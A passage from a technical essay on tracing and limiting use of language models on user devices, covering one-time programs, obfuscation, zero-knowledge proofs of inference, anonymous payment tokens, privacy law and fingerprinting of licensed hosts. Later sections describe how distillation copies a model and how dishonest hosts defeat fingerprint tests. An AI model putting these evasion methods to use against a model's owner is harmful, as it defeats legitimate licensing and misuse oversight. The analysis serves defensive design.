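or about 26 terabytes. The model itself takes up 7 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the user would need more than two days to download the circuit for one token. A 500-token response would take about 13,000 terabytes, and the circuit also has to process every token of the prompt. Smaller weights or a cleverer circuit might reduce these figures several times over, but a reduction of a thousandfold would still leave 13 terabytes per response.

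Goldwasser and colleagues recognised that size was their scheme's main drawback. A shielded processor with a counter, essentially a TEE, needs only a small program file, but the secure hardware then has to run the whole computation. They showed that a scheme with both a small file and hardware that does little work would solve what was then a central open problem in cryptography. Fully homomorphic encryption has since solved that problem in principle, but it is too slow to be useful here.

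### Phones in place of tokens

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in 2022 that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever built the memory tokens for real-world use. His blog post, also called *One-Time Programs*, introduces a way to imitate them with hardware people already own. Phones and cloud backup services protect encryption keys with what Apple calls a counter lockbox. It releases a key to anyone who enters the right password and deletes the key after too many wrong guesses.

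To imitate one memory token, the owner uses two lockboxes that each allow a single guess. He locks one key with the password "0" and the other with "1", then shuffles the boxes. An honest user who wants the first key tries "0" on both. One box opens and the other deletes its key. A cheater can try "0" on one box and, if it opens, "1" on the other, which gets him both keys half the time. The owner can make this very unlikely by splitting each key into many pieces and putting each piece in its own lockbox, because one wrong guess then destroys the key.

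Eldridge, Goel and colleagues use error-correcting codes to reduce the number of lockboxes in *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware*, the paper behind the post. The user encodes his input with extra bits, so that he would have to cheat successfully at many positions to obtain a second valid input. The researchers calculate that keeping the chance of successful cheating below 2⁻⁵⁰ takes 10,528 lockboxes for a 256-bit input, or about 41 per bit, and 113,440 for a 5,000-bit input.

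An iPhone or iPad appears to hold up to 1,024 lockboxes, which cost about $0.30 each. Other companies' software can reach them only after someone has removed Apple's restrictions. A token from Llama 3's vocabulary takes 17 bits, so 5,000 bits hold a prompt of just under 300 tokens. A single call with such a prompt would use up the lockboxes of 111 iPads, worth about $33,000. Eldridge and colleagues also have a version that needs 10,528 lockboxes for an input of any length, but it relies on cryptography that they consider mainly of theoretical interest. They call the practical uses of their scheme somewhat limited and suggest short inputs such as passwords and Bitcoin addresses.

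An earlier prototype, *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019), delivers a whole computer to the user. The processor runs the program in a protected mode, and the computer's security chip stores a flag marking the program as used. This works much like counting calls in a TEE.

Quantum physics offers another substitute for tokens, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. But that alone doesn't limit a quantum program to one run. *Information Theoretic One-Time Programs from Geometrically Local QNC₀ Adversaries* (2025) explains that if a program always gives the same answer to the same input, the user can read the answer while barely disturbing the state, then run the computation backwards and try another input. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) therefore studies programs whose answers are partly random. A language model can be such a program, but the user would need a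 quantum computer able to run it.

*Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Stambler, 2026) uses quantum states only for the memory tokens, so the 26-terabyte circuit is still needed. The owner stores secrets in single quantum bits that the user can measure in either of two ways, and a measurement that reliably reveals one kind of secret destroys most of the information about the other. The security proof treats the scheme's hash function as ideal and assumes that the attacker sends it only non-quantum inputs. Security against stronger quantum attackers is a conjecture.

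### Scrambling the permission check

An online scheme doesn't need to count uses on the device, but it must keep the user from removing the permission check. One way to do this is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. Ordinary methods rename variables, add false branches, encrypt data or translate the code into instructions for a virtual processor. Cheng and colleagues suggest weaving the check into a model's attention layers, shuffling the blocks of code and adding code that does nothing. This hardly slows the model down, but they acknowledge that it gives no guarantee and that a determined attacker can undo it.

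Language models are probably harder to protect this way than most software, because a user with one valid token can copy the weights while the program runs, without understanding how it checks tokens. The weights are inputs to large matrix multiplications, which are easy to find because they take up most of the running time.

Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing beyond its outputs. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Their counterexample uses two programs that contain the same two long secret numbers, a and b. The first outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise. The second takes another program as its input and outputs 1 if that program turns a into b. Someone who has the first program as a file, however scrambled, can feed it to the second and get 1. Someone who can only send inputs to the two programs and see their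 outputs would have to guess a. The file therefore always reveals something that the outputs don't. These programs are contrived, and the result doesn't show that a language model can't be obfuscated.

### Obfuscation with a weaker guarantee

Barak's group also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Suppose two programs of the same size compute x + x and 2x, so they give the same output for every input. If one of them is obfuscated with iO, nobody can feasibly tell which one it was.

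Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 that iO is possible under four assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded. Two are that certain systems of linear equations are infeasible to solve when the equations contain errors. The third is that very simple circuits can stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random. The fourth concerns elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break it. All four must hold even against attackers with far more computing time than cryptographers usually allow.

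The construction shows that iO can exist, but it is far too slow for practical use. Cheng and colleagues cite its "severe scalability and performance issues" and use it only to show what is possible in theory. No published version appears able to handle a program anywhere near the size of a language model.

### Would it protect the model?

*OML* includes three theorems about what its permission scheme can achieve. By Theorem 1, an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised calls can always copy the model. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the attacker can request every answer and store them in a table. This is not a practical threat, since Llama 3's vocabulary allows more than 10⁵¹ different ten-token prompts. The theorem applies equally to a model behind an API.

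Theorem 2 states that iO and a secure signature scheme are enough to build an OML model. The owner puts a signature check in front of the model, as in the construction that fails in ordinary software, then obfuscates the combined program, C, with iO and publishes the result. Without a valid token, C returns noise.

The part about forged tokens is sound, provided the user can't find two inputs with the same h(x). To get a good answer to an unauthorised input from this program, a user must supply a valid signature, and forging one without the owner would break the signature scheme.

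The proof that nobody can extract the model doesn't work. It compares C with a second program that computes the same function but has the check entangled with the model. After iO, nobody can tell the two apart. According to the proof, an attack that removed the check from C would also work on the second program, where the check is inseparable by construction, and this would contradict indistinguishability.

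But there is no contradiction if the attack works on both programs, because indistinguishability requires only that it succeed about equally often on each. In the earlier example, iO hides whether the programmer wrote x + x or 2x, but it doesn't hide that the program doubles its input. To reach a contradiction, the proof would need a second program already known to resist extraction, and the theorem is supposed to establish that such a program exists.

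For some models, the theorem's conclusion is false. In the earlier example of a weighted sum, two authorised calls are enough to reveal both weights. The user can then write his own program for the sum, and no obfuscation can prevent this.

A different proof might still work for models that are harder to learn from their answers. Cryptographers often combine iO with a check that they can secretly disable for one input. If no valid token exists for that input, the program can only return noise there, so they can delete the model's answer without anyone being able to detect the change. Doing this for every unauthorised input would leave a program that contains only the answers the user is authorised to receive. There are so many possible prompts that this would need very strong assumptions, and Cheng and colleagues don't attempt it.

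### How many answers make a copy?

Theorem 3 puts a number on the calls that an owner can safely authorise, or seems to. Let ε be the average error the attacker will accept in his copy, δ the chance that his attempt fails, and d a measure of how complex the family of possible models is. The theorem shows that he can succeed with a number of answers on the order of

N = (d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the owner must keep the number of authorised calls below this order of magnitude. They are right, because a known attack succeeds at this level, at least for someone with enough computing power to find the model that best fits the answers. But staying below the limit doesn't make the model safe, because a better attack may need far fewer answers.

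The difference can be large. For the weighted sum, two calls were enough, but the limit is about 660 if the unknown constant in the theorem is set to 1. That figure is (2 + 4.6) / 0.01, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01, and d = 2 because the sum has two weights.

For a language model with 7 billion weights, d is at least on the order of 7 billion. With the same ε and δ, the limit is about 700 billion calls. A device that writes one answer every 50 seconds would take more than a million years to reach that limit, so an owner could satisfy the theorem without ever refusing a call.

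Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, requires far fewer outputs than the limit from Theorem 3. In 2023, researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by training Meta's 7-billion-weight LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, about 13 million times fewer than that limit. Generating the examples cost less than $500. In the researchers' small blind comparison, people preferred Alpaca's answers and the OpenAI model's answers about equally often. In 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass on much of the reasoning ability of its R1 model to smaller ones.

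The comparison is imperfect because the theorem concerns copies that closely match the original on average, whatever the original is. Alpaca's makers started from a model that could already write English, and each answer gave them many tokens to train on. They also didn't need to match the original everywhere. Researchers at Berkeley found later in 2023 that such imitations picked up the original's style much better than its knowledge, and improved little on tasks that the collected answers didn't cover. This may not matter to an attacker who wants one particular ability, since he can choose questions that cover it.

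A device running continuously could collect 52,000 answers in 30 days, and so could 52 customers with 1,000 prepaid calls each. A lifetime cap low enough to prevent this would also block honest customers, since someone who makes 50 calls a day reaches 52,000 in less than three years. Better protection for the weights would not prevent this kind of copying, because it requires only answers that the user is entitled to read.

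## What can a log entry prove, and what does it reveal about the user?

The model's owner wants to know whether the entries in a log are true, and the user wants to know how much they reveal. An enclave's signature proves an entry is true only as long as the hardware is secure. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, and can show that a committed model produced a given output from a given input without revealing anything else.

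### Proving one weighted sum

The prover first commits to the weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them. After that, the prover can't change the weights but can still prove individual facts about them. The prover then writes the model's computation as equations between whole numbers and proves that the equations hold for the given input and output. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main tools, including the sumcheck protocol, which handles the matrix multiplications.

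Take the weights 3 and 2 and the input (2, 1), which give 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. The prover describes the weights by the line w(t) = 3 − t, which is 3 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 1, and the input by x(t) = 2 − t. He multiplies the two and sends the verifier the result:

g(t) = (3 − t)(2 − t) = 6 − 5t + t².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 2 = 8. She then picks a random t, say 7, and computes g(7) = 20 and x(7) = −5. The prover tells her that w(7) = −4 and proves that this value fits his commitment. Since (−4) × (−5) = 20, she accepts.

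A prover who claimed 9 would have to send a different polynomial, with values at 0 and 1 that add up to 9. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than two points, so a t chosen at random from billions of values would almost certainly expose the false claim. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms.

Steps that aren't sums of products, such as the softmax in a language model, are checked against a table. The prover commits to a list of all valid input-output pairs and shows that every pair it used is in the list. It derives each random value t from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so the verifier doesn't have to send t. The prover can then attach the finished proof to a log entry as a file.

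The value w(7) = −4 reveals something about the weights, and a second value would reveal both of them. A zero-knowledge system masks such values. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) presents a fast system without this masking and calculates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a whole model. That leak matters little in a log, because the owner who checks the proofs already has the weights. The user needs the masking more, since he may want to prove an entry is true without showing his prompt.

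### The cost of a proof

The 2024 system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. *DiFR* (2025) cites an extrapolation from this figure that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, assuming a new proof for every token. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. The prover runs the finished text through the model in a single pass and shows that each token follows from the ones before it.

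The table gives the speeds the developers report. The systems differ in what they prove and how well they hide it, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Time to check | Prover's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2, 13 billion weights | 2.6 | under 200 kB | 2.4 s (7-billion version) | One A100 |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3, 270 million | 1.4 | not given | 1–3.7 s | Server CPU |
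| Attestable, 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB | not given | One H100 |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s | One H100 |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | One RTX PRO 6000 |

The checking time for zkLLM comes from a later test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Attestable's figures come from its own blog, and the company hasn't published its code, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

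FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, proves inference for by far the largest model in the table. Infobae, citing Anthropic's paper, reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. About 17 billion of the model's weights are active for each token, which helps explain FlashProve's speed. FlashProve works on batches of 24 requests, so at 110 tokens a second, a batch of full-length requests takes almost four minutes. Solberg points out that each proof checks only one generated token by default. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but with a looser test.

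A Sable proof covers every generated token, including the random choices made when the model doesn't always pick the most likely token. The trade-off is that the proof is much larger and isn't zero-knowledge.

Both systems prove inference for a version of the model that computes entirely with whole numbers. Ordinary inference rounds slightly differently depending on the software and hardware, so there is no single correct answer to prove. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. An API provider may not want to serve a changed model, but an owner who distributes a model to devices could ship the whole-number version from the start, although users would have to accept the loss of quality.

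### Why the user's device can't easily produce the proof

All the large models in the table ran on data-centre or workstation cards. FlashProve also needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. If a phone took 40 seconds to write an answer and the same ratio held, the proof would take about half an hour.

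Proving is also slow for small models without a graphics card. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2 took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads, and the large version took 526 seconds. Longer texts take less time per token, since going from 4 to 32 tokens increased the total time only about 1.8 times. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the layers with hashes so that many machines can share the work, but a user usually has only one machine.

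Proofs are also a burden for the owner. A device that makes 50 calls a day would send him almost 1 GB of FlashProve proofs daily. With 10,000 such devices, he would receive 500,000 proofs a day, totaling more than 9 TB, and need about five 24-thread processors running continuously to check them. An enclave's signature takes up 64 bytes in a common format, and one processor core could check 500,000 signed entries in about a minute.

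Spot checks are much faster than full proofs. The sampled protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate values and reveals only a few, chosen at random. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference with the same model. However, one check can miss a false computation, and the revealed values may disclose information about the prompt. *FlashProve-Next* also samples, but keeps the sampled values hidden. With *FlashProve-Next*'s default settings, a cheater could skip almost half the computation of every response and still pass.

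### A proof compared with an enclave's signature

A proof of inference remains convincing even if attackers break every TEE on the market, whereas such a break may make an enclave's signature worthless. But the signature can attest to anything the enclave program did, such as reading the counter, checking a permission token or scanning a prompt for abuse, while the proof covers only the model's arithmetic.

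For tracing on user devices, the bigger problem is who makes the proof. The prover needs the weights and every intermediate value in readable form, so a user who can prove an inference can also run the model without proving anything, which breaks exclusivity. The owner could have the enclave make the proof, but the proof would add little. A sound enclave's signature is already enough, and if the enclave isn't sound, the user can take the weights and run the model without logging it. Proofs for the entries that were logged would not recover the missing ones.

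Proofs are more useful when a company runs the model and the customer doubts which model is being used. The company already has the weights, and the customer can't tell from the text which model wrote it. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of a compressed version, the classifiers were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

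### Calls that were never entered

A proof shows that one set of weights produced one output from one input. To prove that a log is complete, the user would have to show that they ran no other inference on any computer they have ever used, and no set of equations describes that condition.

A user can also pad the log. *FlashProve-Next* notes that its proof shows the prover holds a valid record of the computation, whichever machine produced it. The user could generate and prove a thousand harmless calls but leave out the one that matters, and the number of entries would make the log look complete.

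Usage receipts have the same limit. According to *DICOMPUTE* (Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues, 2026), they help auditors but don't prove that an operator did the work correctly. The paper proposes a network in which independent operators run models for paying customers. Operators record signed receipts during the work, and the network settles the accounts later, so answers don't have to wait for payments. Under the network's rules, no request may be billed twice, failed requests follow the refund policy, and payments must match validated usage. Kakkad and colleagues work for the company behind the system and report no measurements.

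Receipts in that market still form a fairly complete record, because an operator who loses one loses money. But on a private device, the user is both customer and operator. He benefits when receipts go missing, and there is no other party to notice, so the enclave has to ensure that the log is complete.

### Why hashing a short prompt doesn't hide it

The log designs described so far store a hash of each prompt, h(x), so that the owner doesn't see the text. The hash hides the text only if the owner can't guess it. Suppose a clinic's software sends "Summarise the record of patient" followed by a ten-digit number. There are ten billion possible prompts, and a good home graphics card can compute about 20 billion hashes a second with a common hash function. The owner could therefore try them all in about half a second and learn which patient each entry concerns. Answers are even easier to guess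 when the model replies only "yes" or "no".

The remedy is to mix in a random value, called a salt. For each call, the enclave draws a 128-bit salt s and logs

c = h(s, x).

The owner now has to guess s as well, which would take the same card about 5 × 10²⁰ years. In a dispute, the user reveals s and x, and the owner recomputes c. The user can't claim to have used a different prompt, because that would require finding another pair with the same hash. A value like c, which hides its content but prevents the user from changing it later, is called a salted commitment.

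Every entry needs a new salt, or identical prompts would give identical entries and the owner could count how often the clinic looked up the same patient. The enclave should also keep a sealed copy of the salts, so a user can't avoid an investigation by claiming to have lost them.

Salting makes it harder to find where a dangerous prompt was used. An owner who learned of one could search all his logs for its plain hash, but if the hashes are salted, each device has to search for him. Even with salting, the owner still sees when each call took place, and probably how long it was. Kakkad and colleagues list prompt lengths, timing, identifiers and accounting records as data that need their own protection.

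### What each purpose needs

Most reasons for tracing don't require the text of the calls.

| Purpose | What the owner needs | Does he need the user's name? |
|---|---|---|
| See how widely people use the model | A rough total | No |
| Sell prepaid calls | A count | Only at the sale |
| Enforce a licence | Evidence that the user holds one | Sometimes |
| Settle a dispute about an answer | A salted commitment that the user can open | Yes, once there is a dispute |
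| Investigate misuse | The text, or a judgement about it | Usually |

An owner who wants only to be paid has no good reason to collect the rest.

### Paying for a call without giving a name

In the early 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum proposed blind signatures, which let someone sign a message without seeing it. *A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services* (2024) applies them to language models, so that users can buy calls under their own names and use them anonymously.

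Here is a purchase with small numbers. The owner's public key consists of n = 33 and the exponent 3, and his secret exponent is 7. The user chooses a serial number, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2. He computes

5 × 2³ mod 33 = 7

and sends the 7 with his payment. The owner signs it by computing 7⁷ mod 33 = 28. The user divides 28 by his blinding factor and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5, because 14³ mod 33 = 5.

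To make a call, the user sends the owner the serial number 5 and the signature 14, along with the salted commitment and the enclave's fresh random number. The owner checks the signature. If the serial number isn't in his list of spent tokens, he adds it and signs the random number, and the enclave runs the model. The owner has a log entry for the call but can't connect it to the sale, where he saw only 7 and 28, because other serial numbers would also have produced the 7, each with a different blinding factor. Real systems use keys of more than 600 digits, and they sign a hash of the serial number so that nobody can multiply old signatures to make new ones.

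Privacy Pass, which researchers and the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2018, uses tokens like these on the web. A visitor solves one puzzle to show that they are human and receives a batch of tokens that let them skip later puzzles. The IETF published a standard for it in 2024, with one type of token that only the issuer can check and another that anyone with the public key can check. The second type suits an enclave that has to accept tokens offline.

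Apple already uses single-use credentials based on blind signatures to admit requests to Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Two draft standards from 2025 avoid the need for a separate token per call. With *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, a user can present one credential a fixed number of times, and the service can't link those uses to each other. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, by Samuel Schlesinger and Jonathan Katz, each token holds a balance. The user proves that they have enough credit without revealing how much, and receives a new token for the remainder. This suits language models because the price of a call can depend on the length of the answer.

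The cryptography hides only the link between the sale and the call. An internet address or a device key sent with the token would reveal that link, so the user has to connect through a relay. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) sends requests through a mix network, which passes them through several servers and adds dummy traffic to obscure the timing. *A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services* describes partially blind signatures, which let the owner put a visible expiry date on a token. That date identifies the customer if nobody else bought tokens that expire on the same day.

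### Catching a token spent twice

When a phone is online, the owner refuses any serial number he has seen before. But a user could copy one token to two offline phones and spend it on both, and the owner would find out only when the phones next reported. The owner would then want a way to identify that user without identifying anyone else.

Digital cash solved this problem with a little algebra. Suppose the user's account number is u = 7. Each token also contains a secret number that the user chose for that token alone, here s = 4. When he spends the token, the enclave picks a random number R, and the record shows

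T = u + R × s mod 11.

The first phone picks R = 2 and records T = 4. From this record alone, every account number from 0 to 10 is possible, because each fits some value of s. The second phone picks R = 5 and records T = 5. The owner now has two equations with two unknowns, and subtracting the first from the second gives 3s = 1 mod 11, so s = 4 and u = 7. An honest user never leaves more than one equation per token. When the owner issues a token, the user has to prove that it contains his real account number, which he can do in zero knowledge.

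Isamu Teranishi, Jun Furukawa and Kazue Sako extended the idea in 2004 to k-times anonymous authentication. A user gets one credential that is good for k uses. Each use leaves one of k tags, which the model's owner can't link to each other. A user who goes past k uses has to repeat a tag, and the two records with that tag reveal who they are. Jan Camenisch and colleagues published a version in 2006 that renews the allowance each time period, which would suit a licence for 1,000 calls a month.

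These schemes catch people who use more than they paid for, but someone who pays for every call and uses the model to plan a crime stays anonymous. A model owner who adopts these schemes for billing cannot ban customers for what they asked without adding a separate check of the content.

### Totals with added noise

An owner who wants only statistics can ask each enclave to add random noise to its count before reporting it. Differential privacy is the usual way to decide how much noise to add, and a number ε sets the strength of its guarantee. With ε = 1, any given report is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely under the user's true count as under any other allowed count, so the owner can learn little about the user from the report.

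Suppose a device can make up to 350 calls a week. To hide the actual number at ε = 1, the enclave adds noise with a standard deviation of about 495. If the user made 200 calls, the report might be −150 or 600, which is too inaccurate for billing. Across 10,000 devices, most of the noise cancels out. If they average 200 calls each, the total is 2 million with a typical error of 49,500, or about 2.5 per cent.

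Two servers that don't share their data can reduce the error further. In Prio, a system from 2017, each device splits its count into two random-looking parts, such as 731 and −531 for a count of 200, and sends one to each server. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and the total count can be recovered only by adding the two sums. The servers then need to add noise only once, which reduces the error to about 0.025 per cent. However, if the servers secretly combine the parts they received, they can read every count.

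Regular reports weaken the protection that differential privacy gives, because weekly reports at ε = 1 each can add up to ε = 52 over a year. Kakkad and colleagues point out that differential privacy protects published statistics but doesn't make an ordinary request private.

### Private prompts and traceable misuse

The hardest conflict is over logging the content of prompts. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) write in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* that users currently can either run a weaker model locally and keep their data private, or send their queries to someone else's server and get a better model. A local model that reports its prompts gives users the weaker model without the privacy.

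The argument for recording content is that nothing else shows misuse. A request for help with a chemistry exam and a request for help with a poison look the same in a log that only counts calls. Some misuse shows only across many calls, each harmless by itself. API providers already keep and review conversations for this reason, and a dangerous model is arguably no safer when it runs on a user's device.

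The argument against keeping a record is that people tell a private model things they would tell nobody else, and the record can end up in the wrong hands even if its owner means well. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. Thieves and governments may also want such records.

For models that fit on a phone today, the privacy argument against logging content seems stronger than the argument for it. Someone planning a crime can download a comparable open model that keeps no log, so a content log would mostly contain the prompts of people with nothing to hide. The case for logging content would be stronger for a model that could do serious harm and had no unlogged equivalent.

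### Reporting only flags

A compromise is to run a classifier inside the enclave that checks each prompt and answer. The enclave reports only that a call looked dangerous, and the text never leaves the device. The enclave could also refuse the request and report nothing. This is the least intrusive option, but the owner wouldn't know if someone kept trying.

False alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a million devices each make 50 calls a day, and one call in 100,000 is dangerous. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous calls and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would flag 450 dangerous calls a day and about 50,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 per cent of the flags would implicate innocent people.

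Waiting for several flags reduces false alarms, but it helps less with users whose work regularly triggers them. A toxicologist would set off the alarm every day, whereas if false alarms were random, a device that made 350 calls a week would have a 0.6 per cent chance of three or more that week. Waiting would also miss someone who needed only one dangerous answer.

Apple proposed a similar system in 2021 for photos that users were about to upload to its cloud. Phones would compare the photos with a database of known child-abuse images, and Apple would learn of matches only after there were about 30. Fourteen security researchers, including Ross Anderson, objected in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) that such a system could search for anything a government added to the database. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

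An enclave partly addresses this objection, because the user can read its program and confirm that only flags leave the device. But the user can't tell from a classifier's code what its weights will flag. The owner could train it to recognise a political slogan, and users would have trouble finding out. An independent auditor could test the classifier and sign the version that passed, though the user would then have to trust the auditor.

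### What data-protection law allows

Ansari observes that monitoring individual queries affects privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on query monitoring is less developed than the technology. EU rules already restrict a logging scheme considerably.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. A log tied to a named customer falls under it even if the prompts are hashed, because the times and counts are still about the customer. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymized data aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the person. Anonymous tokens and salted commitments might so take an owner's log outside the regulation, but plain hashes of guessable prompts probably wouldn't.

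Where the GDPR applies, the model's owner may collect only what the stated purpose requires and keep it only as long as necessary. An owner who sells prepaid calls to the model will struggle to justify collecting text. Health data and political opinions have stricter rules, and a hospital that let the owner receive its patients' records would need its own legal basis. People can also demand that a company erase their data, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can alter. The enclave can address this by deleting the prompt and the salt used in its commitment. The commitment stays in the chain of hashes, but nobody can connect it to the text any more.

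The EU's ePrivacy Directive also requires a user's consent for reading information from their device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service they asked for. Counting calls to the model for a prepaid package plausibly meets that test. Scanning prompts for the model owner's safety purposes is harder to justify as strictly necessary, and consent means little if the user can't run the model without giving it.

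A law could require logging, but it would have to be proportionate. The Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications regardless of suspicion, though it allows exceptions for cases such as serious threats to national security. Those records covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. A law that required the text of every prompt to be logged would be much more intrusive and would probably face the same challenge.

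## What can an owner do when calls cannot be forced into the log?

To get a complete log today, an owner needs a phone maker's signature, hardware that resists tampering by the person holding it, or far faster encryption than exists. An owner without any of these can still learn something about how people use the model. They can test public services for unreported use, keep part of the model on their own server, or tie each copy of the weights to one machine.

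### Fingerprints and a deposit

Cheng and colleagues chose testing for OML 1.0, their first release. Licensees get ordinary weights that they can read, run and fine-tune, so the owner gives up exclusivity entirely. The scheme is meant for hosts, companies that offer the model to the public as a service. A host puts down a deposit and promises to report every query to a platform, which returns a signed permission and charges for the use.

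The owner checks this promise with fingerprints, which are secret question-and-answer pairs. One pair might be "What did the lighthouse keeper plant in March?" and "Eleven blue onions". No other model would give that answer. To teach the model these pairs, the owner fine-tunes the finished model to minimise a weighted sum of its errors on ordinary tasks, its errors on the fingerprints, and a penalty for forgetting its earlier training.

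Testers then pose as customers and ask the host's service the secret questions. If the answer matches and the platform has no permission on record for that question, the host has used the model without reporting it and loses its deposit. The testers know only the questions, so a dishonest tester can't frame a host without guessing the answer.

Suppose a host leaves a share α of its queries unreported and can't tell a test from a customer's question. Each test then has a chance α of landing among the unreported queries and exposing the host, and a chance 1 − α of missing. If the tests are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so the owner catches the host with probability

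P = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

With α = 5% and n = 100, P is 99.4 per cent. Smaller amounts of cheating take many more tests to find:

| Share of queries unreported | Tests for a 99% chance of catching the host |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

The owner can use each question only once, because a host that learns the question can train the answer out of the model. The number of fingerprints therefore limits the number of tests. Cheng and colleagues calculate that, with 1,024 fingerprints, a host that reports less than 98.6 per cent of its queries has at most a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection.

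A deposit at least as large as the fees a host owes is enough to remove any expected profit from hiding queries. A host that owes F saves αF by hiding a share α of its queries. The probability P that it is caught is at least α, even with a single test, so with a deposit of F or more it can expect to lose at least αF.

The formula holds only if the host hides queries at random. A host that reports all its public traffic and hides only its own staff's calls will pass every test. The formula also offers little reassurance to an owner worried about safety. If a host hides one harmful call in a million, 1,000 tests have a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it.

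### How many fingerprints survive

Cheng and colleagues tested their fingerprints on Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. Questions made of random characters did the least damage to the model's other abilities, but a host could easily filter them out. The team therefore had another language model write natural-sounding questions, and limited the damage by averaging the new weights with the original ones. The model could then hold 1,024 fingerprints and still score close to the original on six multiple-choice tasks.

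Hosts often fine-tune a model for their own field, which can erase fingerprints by accident. After fine-tuning on 50,000 general instructions, these remained:

| Fingerprints trained in | Still working | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

If only half the fingerprints still work, 100 tests have a 92 per cent chance of detecting a host that hides 5 per cent of its queries, compared with 99.4 per cent if all the fingerprints work.

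A host's system prompt, the standing instructions it adds to each customer's question, can also suppress the secret answers. When Mistral-7B was given 1,024 fingerprints and tested under typical system prompts, 47 per cent of them worked in the version trained to follow instructions and 62 per cent in the other version. Including sample prompts in the fingerprint training raised both figures to at least 98 per cent. The instruction-following version lost no quality, but the other version's quality score fell from 0.55 to 0.46.

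A host may also hold several licensed copies with different fingerprints and return only the answers on which they agree. To counter this, Cheng and colleagues put each fingerprint into many copies, in overlapping groups, and narrow down the suspects test by test. If the owner could choose each group after seeing the earlier results, finding two colluding copies among 1,000 would take about 60 fingerprints, and finding ten about 1,100. In practice, the owner must train the fingerprints into the copies before releasing them, and so needs more.

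Hosts that deliberately evade the tests are a bigger problem. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten published fingerprinting schemes as a dishonest host would. The attacks defeated every fingerprint in eight schemes, 94 per cent in another and 65 per cent in the last, while keeping the model useful to customers. Four of the five researchers also worked on *OML*, so they had no obvious reason to make fingerprints look weak.

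Other researchers are trying to close this gap. *iSeal* (2025) assumes a thief who controls both the weights and the program that runs them. It proposes encrypted fingerprints and a test that accepts answers similar to the expected one, so that small changes to the output don't defeat the test. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and searches for additions to a question that change the model's answer to an unlikely option chosen in advance.

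The evidence on accidental damage is mixed too. According to the 2026 paper, an earlier method called TRAP misses copies that have been fine-tuned or quantised (stored with less precise numbers). *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says TRAP still works after minor modifications and lists a newer method, LLMPrint, as resilient to both fine-tuning and quantisation. Such changes are easier to withstand than a host's deliberate attempts to make the test fail, so an owner shouldn't rely on the 99.4 per cent figure against a host that makes them.

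### The user nobody tests

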